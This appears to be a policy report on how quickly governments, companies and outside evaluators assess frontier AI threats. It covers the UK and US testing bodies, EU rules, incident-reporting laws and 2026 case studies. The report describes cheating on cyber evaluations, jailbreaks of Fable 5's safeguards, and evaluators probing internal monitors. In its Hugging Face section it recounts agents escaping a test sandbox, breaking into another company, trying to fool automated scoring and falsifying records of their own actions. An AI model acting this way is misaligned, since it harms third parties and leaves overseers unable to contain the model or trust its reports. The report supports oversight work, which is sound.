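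They would also have to use only documents written before the event, such as contact lists, agreements and rosters, to decide whether a network existed. Otherwise, they could find a network behind every success in hindsight. The result could still favour standing networks, but it could also show that the weak claim is false.

### The parts that recur in the fast cases

Access to the evidence is the best-supported explanation for speed. In every fast case, the assessors could examine the threat itself or got good data from people who could. The most convincing comparisons are between cases handled by the same organisation, because its staff, rules and reputation vary less than those of different organisations. WHO took 20 days to learn that COVID-19 spread between people, when China controlled the evidence, but it classified Omicron two days after South Africa reported it. The two decisions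 differed in other ways, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's error over Fukushima and the missing details in the H5N1 data also support this explanation.

Shared methods and baselines have the next strongest support. Cryptographers had a common measure of the work an attack needs, WHO's advisers worked from written categories, and the Ring of Five knew that any ruthenium-106 in the open air was abnormal. Delays followed where these were missing, as with Japan's relocation threshold and the untested American cattle. The support is less complete because a method can also fail when people need it, as Japan's dose-forecasting program did.

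Working relationships appear in nearly all the fast cases. South Africa's private and public laboratories had such ties with each other, as did the worm analysts among themselves, and American laboratories lost time early in the COVID-19 pandemic because they lacked them. But relationships are hard to separate from expertise, since specialists in a small field usually know one another. Swift trust and the response to Chen's preprint also suggest that a recognised role or a public argument can sometimes substitute for a working relationship.

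The evidence that a mandate is necessary is mixed. The worm analysts, the Ring of Five and the cryptographers all did sound work without one. An official judgement mattered more after the analysis, when a hospital or system manager had to choose between conflicting advice, and for countries that could not assess Omicron themselves. The most helpful mandates also settled in advance who would decide and what would follow. A mandate to publish conclusions does little to help a body that cannot obtain the evidence.

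The cases give the least support to the idea that speed requires a permanent, named organisation with its own budget. The worm analysts had no such organisation, and the cryptographers' group was a day old. Such an organisation may still be the best way to keep contacts and baselines up to date over many years, but cases lasting days or weeks are a poor test of that.

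## Government centres and reporting channels for frontier AI

When an AI model does something alarming before its release, employees of the company that built it usually notice first, and outsiders can examine the model only if the company agrees. How quickly a government centre can assess the threat therefore depends largely on the access it has arranged in advance. By December 2026 Britain, the United States and the European Union had all created bodies for this work, with very different budgets and legal powers.

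### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, comes closest to a permanent laboratory for frontier AI. According to its website, it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In May 2024 it had about 30 researchers. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

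In the winter of 2023–24, its staff began examining models' capabilities and risks before release (pre-deployment testing). They study whether a model could help someone attack computers or misuse chemistry and biology, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control.

In a typical cyber test, staff place the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer system, and give it software tools and a target. Simple tests consist of a single puzzle, such as finding a hidden file. Harder ones use a *cyber range*, a mock company network in which the model must complete many steps, each depending on the one before. Staff record how far the model gets and compare the result with those of earlier models.

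The reliability of the comparison depends on the test conditions. The AI Security Institute found that a model's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power, so a test with a tight limit can make a dangerous model look safe. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure, so staff also read the records of what the model did, which takes longer than adding up scores.

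Years of such tests have given the institute a baseline. GPT-5.5, for example, was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. In 2026 the institute estimated that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. With this baseline, staff can tell within one round of testing whether a new model fits the trend, much as influenza laboratories can with a new strain.

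The institute publishes much of this work. Its blog carried about 40 posts between January and late October 2026, including results for named models and a report on its own failure to contain agents during a cyber test. It also releases its testing software, Inspect, for free so that others can repeat its methods. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents the institute's longer report, which draws on two years of tests, as shared evidence for officials and the public.

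The institute's main weakness is its mandate as a research organisation, which gives it no legal right to inspect models. It sees unreleased models because companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to show them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. A legal right would protect the institute's access if a company withdrew, but companies might tell a regulator less than they tell a research partner.

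Its leadership has changed too. In September the Cabinet Office announced the appointment of Jade Leung, the institute's former technology chief, as Vice-Chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. By the end of November the institute had two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The scientific staff affect the speed of threat assessment more than the directors do, but a company with an urgent finding needs to know who is in charge.

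### The American centre

The United States founded an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

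The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature method used $100,000 of computing, so paying for a hundred such projects would use up the centre's annual budget. In June a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor called even that insufficient but withdrew his own amendment for $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

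CAISI's leadership has been unsettled since the spring. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the outset. Officials expected to name a replacement within weeks, but in November the head of NIST was still also running CAISI.

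Before 2026 the centre obtained evidence much as its British counterpart did. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every frontier company.

In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre. The questions cover *dual-use* knowledge, which could serve good or harmful purposes, and test how much a model helps a novice. The roughly 30 models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially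 dangerous.

The first test appeared 20 months after the partnership began in February 2025. That is too slow for an emergency, but the government can now apply the test to the next model within days. Scale has offered to build more tests in other subjects.

The centre has stopped publishing its own reports. As late as July, it and the British institute published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that the model trailed the leading American ones in cyber skills. In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

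The centre also has a new, informal reporting line to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science adviser and its national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the adviser and the director to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

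Critics of the arrangement fear that politicians could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Its defenders answer that officials close to the president get more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official told reporters that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Both sides may be right, because independence matters most for findings the president does not want to hear, and a shorter route to him speeds up decisions on the rest.

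Regular public reports would let outsiders see whether the centre's conclusions had become softer, so the halt in publication undermines confidence more than the reporting line does. The planned move in October did not cause the halt, which came earlier, though White House officials may already have been helping to run the centre when publication stopped.

### The National Security Agency's classified test

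The president's order of June 2026 gave the NSA the main role in assessing frontier models. Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, the agency helps to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST, the parent of the Commerce Department's centre, has only a consulting role in designing the test.

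The developer may first ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may open the 30-day preview. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that receive the model next, such as companies that run power grids or banks. Public release can come later still, so officials may have more than 30 days before then.

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real and decide which patches should go out first. CERT/CC, CISA and vendors' security teams have long done much of this work, but the order puts the Treasury in charge. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the coming year.

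The White House completed the testing framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but officials would not disclose its contents or name the companies that had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

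Max Fenkell, who runs government relations at Scale, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests and then score higher than they should. That is a good reason to keep test questions secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the rules secret. WHO published its definition of a variant of concern months before Omicron, so every government knew what the label meant when WHO applied it. A hospital or foreign ministry told that a model is "covered" cannot look up what the NSA found.

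Secrecy also affects competition, because a small developer can hardly prepare for rules it has never seen. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right has called for the rules to be published.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert who could catch a mistake. WHO also writes and applies its own variant definitions, but laboratories anywhere can check its judgement against public genomes, while only a small group can check the NSA's.

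The framework is also narrow. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments, so a model unusually good at designing toxins could pass through it unnoticed. Because the framework is voluntary, it fails if an important developer stays out. The Congressional Research Service adds that the review period might be too short to find every danger.

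Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, reports in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the NSA has some of the government's best technical staff and that its AI Security Center already works with the Commerce Department's centre on evaluations. OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations instead. Horizon also reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. The government can thus block foreign access to a model by order, but under its new framework it can examine a model before release only if the developer agrees.

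### The Super Intelligence Force

The June order deals with what a model can do but barely addresses what should happen when a model breaks out of a test or someone steals it. In September, after several reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, the president and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, which he called "morally binding". ABC News reports that the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

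On 4 October the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Four officials lead it, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has until mid-February 2027 to finish its 120-day review.

The task force quickly warned AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary and one of the task force's four leaders, will build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or regulations at its first official meeting.

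The warning gives companies a political reason to report, and a company that depends on federal contracts would be unwise to ignore it. But its condemnation of delay doesn't specify how many hours count as delay. The 1986 nuclear notification treaty is more useful to a duty officer because it lists what a state must report and requires immediate reporting.

Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, points out that CISA has no visible role in the task force. CISA runs the existing channels for reporting cyber incidents and coordinated the American response to Log4Shell. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital would naturally call CISA while the developer called the task force, and somebody would have to connect the two reports.

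### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has a closer parallel to WHO's variant advisory group. Its AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, creates a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can have up to 60 members, who must have current expertise and be independent of AI providers.

The panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if it believes that a model belongs in the Act's top category, models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes such risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the Commission can add equally capable models trained with less computation. An alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and identify a contact at the company.

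The Commission then informs a board of national representatives and decides what to do. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, examine a model through a software connection or its source code, and appoint panel members to help. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce it or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

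A company that refused the Commission's request would risk a large fine. WHO and the IAEA have no comparable powers over the states that supply their evidence. The panel can also start the process itself, whereas WHO's variant group advises when WHO consults it.

The alert still takes several steps. The panel has no investigators of its own and cannot order a company to hand over documents, so it must submit a reasoned request for the Commission to do so. To have grounds for suspicion, its members need evidence from published tests, company reports or their own research. These sources will often be enough for a model already on sale, but seldom for one that only a developer's employees have used. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market.

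### Joint tests between institutes

The national centres keep in touch through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

Its joint tests check whether different laboratories reach the same result with the same model. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first test, which used Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the scores. A later exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. Members also discuss best practice, most recently in Seoul in July 2026.

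Agreeing on test methods in advance is slow work, but it could save days in a crisis. If Japan reported that a model had completed a simulated attack, Britain would need to know whether Japan had used the same computing limits and definition of success as its own. The laboratories that studied SARS in 2003 could pool results quickly because many of them had already settled such questions for influenza.

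The network has contacts and increasingly shared methods, but no authority to assess a threat on behalf of its members. Its joint exercises have mostly used publicly available models. Sharing an unreleased model across borders is much harder because the developer must agree and governments may treat the results as secret.

Some pairs of institutes have worked together more closely. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, under an agreement to share access to models as well as findings. Britain signed a cooperation agreement with Australia's new institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. These ties resemble those between South Africa's laboratories, but a halt in publication and changes of leadership in Washington make the most important one, between Britain and the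 United States, less dependable.

### What companies must report

California was the first American state to make frontier developers report incidents. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble California's, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act imposes a general duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has refused.

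| Channel | What to report | Recipient | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| California, imminent danger to life | The same | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| California, companies with revenue over $500 million | A summary of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally | The Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
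| New York, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A model that meets the threshold for systemic risk | The European Commission | Two weeks |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code |
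| US testing framework, voluntary | Access to a model with advanced cyber skills | The federal government | Up to 30 days before trusted partners |
| Super Intelligence Force, planned | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | A system that the task force is building | No number of hours in its October warning |

The code's deadlines depend on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved. As with WHO's quick assessments, the first report can be incomplete, so a company can file it before it understands what went wrong.

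California's deadline looks generous compared with the 15 minutes an American nuclear plant has to alert local authorities, or the 24 hours a country has to answer WHO about an outbreak. An AI company may need longer to work out what its model did, especially if it has to search millions of records. But it can start that search on the first day and tell California that it has started.

The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline. Under California's law, the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer would therefore not have to report a theft if the thief had not yet used the model. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it results in death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens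 outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Europe's code covers the theft of weights as a security breach, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

American nuclear operators must report when a plant meets a preset condition, even if no radiation has escaped. An equivalent rule for AI would require a report when a model leaves its sandbox or reaches a set score on a test of dangerous capabilities. This would produce more false alarms, which take up staff time, but it would give warning before harm occurs.

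These incident rules mostly don't cover the discovery of a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can design a working attack on a water system. Nothing has gone wrong, so the developer has no incident to report. California would learn of the finding in the next quarterly summary if the company counted it as a catastrophic risk from internal use. The AI Office would normally learn of it from the safety report that the code requires by the time of release. The NSA could learn of it earlier, but only if the developer chose to share it.

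The offices that receive reports also differ in what they can do with them. California's emergency office coordinates responses to earthquakes and wildfires, and New York's financial regulator has expertise in banking. Both can reach the right agencies at night, but neither has a laboratory for testing frontier models. California's law lets the emergency office pass reports to the federal government, so a puzzling case would most likely go from an employee to the company's lawyers, then to the state office, and then to the federal government. Each step can add days. The law partly shortens this route by protecting certain employees who report serious dangers themselves and by requiring the emergency office to accept reports from the public.

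### Sharing between companies and with outside evaluators

Companies can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws that let users bypass safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. A company that discovers a new jailbreak can tell its rivals before criminals try it on the rivals' models, as software vendors do when they share vulnerabilities under embargo.

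The agreement reaches the people best able to interpret a technical finding, and unlike the state laws, it covers capabilities that have not yet caused harm. But sharing is voluntary, and the members compete for customers. A firm has less reason to admit that its own model is unusually dangerous than to share news of an attack that threatens everyone. Governments are not members, so every large developer can receive a warning while the officials who could act on it do not.

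Independent non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research offer a further route. They test models for dangerous skills or deceptive behaviour, sometimes before release, and publish their reports. They typically need the developer's permission, and the terms can affect what the public learns. When METR examined GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report.

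An evaluator's access matters as much as how early it starts. An evaluator who can only type questions and read answers may not notice that a model is behaving well because it recognises a test. Access to the model's written reasoning makes this easier to catch, and access to the company's own monitoring lets the evaluator check whether the company's staff would have caught it. Britain's institute now has some access to company monitoring, since one of its teams tries to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their models internally.

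Under Europe's code, signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators as part of releasing their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. The second exception could matter, because few people have the skills, and the companies being evaluated can pay them far more than a non-profit or a government can.

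## How three frontier AI events of 2026 were assessed

Three events in 2026 tested how quickly governments, companies and outside evaluators could judge a new danger from AI. In April, Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, the US government forced a related model offline about a day after hearing that users could get round the model's safeguards. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and no one worked out whose agents they were until a week after the attack ended.

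### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a complete attack. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms and then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could repair their own products before criminals had similar tools. Anthropic was thus the first to see the signal, held most of the evidence and chose who else could examine it.

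Britain's AI Security Institute also had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* later in April, at most 23 days after the announcement. It did not say when its testing began, so the work may have taken longer.

Staff used capture-the-flag puzzles, the simpler kind of cyber test. Mythos Preview's scores are averages over five runs, and it could use up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the harder puzzles. No model had solved an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

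The institute also tested the model on The Last Ones, one of its cyber ranges, which are mock company networks. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. The next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a simulation centred on industrial control systems. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

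The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also had not found the model's limit, since performance was still improving at the maximum of 100 million tokens.

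People without access to Mythos could say much less about it. Stephenson Harwood describes disagreement over the model and says governments wanted independent verification. On 18 May, almost six weeks after the announcement, *Mythos or mirage* (Jowers, 2026), a commentary on the website of Airbus's security business, still described the institute's evaluation as the "first glimpse" of what the model could do. Outsiders could question the institute's test conditions but could not repeat the test, whereas any sceptic could run Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature method.

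The April judgement held for the version that the institute had tested, but a stronger version made it out of date within weeks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The earlier version had finished The Last Ones in three of ten, but this rise is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally able and shared nine successes in 20 attempts, the newer one would lead by at least that much about 18% of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, because no model had finished it before.

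The institute's estimates of the general trend went out of date just as quickly. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded that pace. It remained unclear whether the two models marked a new trend or a single jump. A baseline that changes this quickly needs people to update it all year, as influenza laboratories do with theirs.

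### Fable 5

Anthropic released two newer models on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards, to the public. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the British institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat those safeguards.

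SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a launch-day post by Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, the staff who play the attacker. His team had got round the safeguards for single questions within a few hours. After two more days, it could sometimes do so for tasks with several steps. Anthropic had warned that some jailbreaks were inevitable.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found its own jailbreak that week and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and that the officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that officials had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, so the government may have been less surprised than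 this account suggests.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said that the government gave the company 90 minutes, starting at 1 p.m. on Friday, to take down both models. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone by about 10 p.m.

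Critics said that the government had acted on one company's report, which only one outside expert had read. Anthropic had shown the report to that expert, Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security. Moussouris herself said that she was the only outside reader, according to *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report.

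Officials insist that they had more to go on. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under-secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Another official said the government ran its own tests once it saw that the issue needed attention, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Neither official gave results or dates. Only about a day separated Jassy's call from the ultimatum, so any new tests in that time must have been brief.

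Few people had a chance to catch a mistake. Kessler said other departments had not reviewed the letter and the rules did not require them to. The letter was also secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. By contrast, WHO announced its reasons for classifying Omicron on the day it did so.

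Moussouris thought the government had overreacted. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her view that the researchers had got Fable to do routine work that defenders need, and that blocking it would make the model less useful for defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the controls, arguing that other models could do the same. The number of signatories is weaker evidence than it seems, because if Moussouris was the only outsider who had read the report, the others were relying on descriptions of it.

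Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". She had held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, but Anthropic, which had the most to lose, had chosen her. Officials would have found it harder to dismiss a reviewer whom both sides had accepted before the dispute.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for export controls before Fable's launch. Anthropic had by then extended access to Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond an approved list, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

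The detailed assessment took place after the models went offline. Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday. The NSA and the Commerce Department's centre rejected the company's first changes as inadequate, a US official told Axios. On 26 June the department allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

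By then Anthropic had repeated Amazon's work on other models, and many weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming more often. According to Anthropic, the government's centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

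This result undermines the case for singling out Fable. An administration official had told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak had not exposed the abilities that worried the government. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could check it. The agencies' demand for further fixes suggests they still saw a problem.

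The two sides also lacked a common measure of severity. Analysts can score a software flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but the AI industry had no agreed scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal rates jailbreaks by how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need and how easily someone could find them. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low for added capability and high for ease of use. An official who focused mainly on ease of use and an engineer who focused mainly on added capability could read the same report and disagree completely about how serious the jailbreak was.

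### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, detected an intruder in its systems in the week of 13 July, after an AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged the break-in. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it used other AI tools to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the break-in in hours, a job that would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

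On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. The company did not know which model was involved or who was running it.

OpenAI held the missing evidence but had not recognised it. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour in a cyber evaluation that ran models without their usual safeguards in a supposedly isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation. The two companies made the connection within a day of comparing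 records.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline and added protections, but the evaluations resumed on 7 July and agents reached the internet the next day.

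The leaders in charge of incident response had not yet understood the messages between agents. It took 23 days after the June alert to identify the link with Hugging Face, and OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Its monitoring had worked several times, but the people who received the alerts treated each one as a local fault.

The public learned the story in stages. The dates below come from the companies' accounts, two Fortune articles (both 2026), and eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

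| Date | Who disclosed it | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI system had broken in, but its owner was unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| By 29 July | Hugging Face | The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions |
| By 30 July | OpenAI | The agents had also accessed accounts at four other services |
| By 6 August | OpenAI | Warning signs went back to May |
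| 26 August | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research separately | Detailed reports on the incident |

Hugging Face's finding that an AI system was responsible held up, as did OpenAI's admission that the system was its own. But the first accounts were incomplete and did not fully agree. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details and neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. The detailed reports came 36 days after OpenAI's first announcement.

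OpenAI brought in outside investigators during its own inquiry. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, worked at its offices for six days from 29 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

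The evidence was difficult to use. The team had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, a problem that influenza laboratories do not have with virus samples.

The investigation had limited independence. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which excluded the May warnings and the later damage to OpenAI's own systems. The company's handling of the incident was also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the work. The investigators acknowledged making some editorial decisions to help keep companies willing to invite outsiders. They also said that OpenAI had answered questions openly, provided more data when asked,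 and removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

Wijk and colleagues differed from OpenAI on one significant point, why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. If that is right, hiding the answers better would not remove the agents' reason to break out.

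Government played little visible part in establishing these facts. Hugging Face reported a crime, but two companies made the connection by comparing records. Non-profit researchers then reviewed the incident at the invitation of the company responsible, and another developer might not invite outside review. By then METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

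### Which questions had no good answer

Assessors had no settled way to get evidence about Mythos Preview. The British institute had tests, a baseline and public money, but its access to the model depended on Anthropic's agreement. Governments without such an arrangement had to rely on the institute or the company. The mandate was also incomplete, since the institute could publish its findings but no body had the job of issuing a judgement on behalf of other countries.

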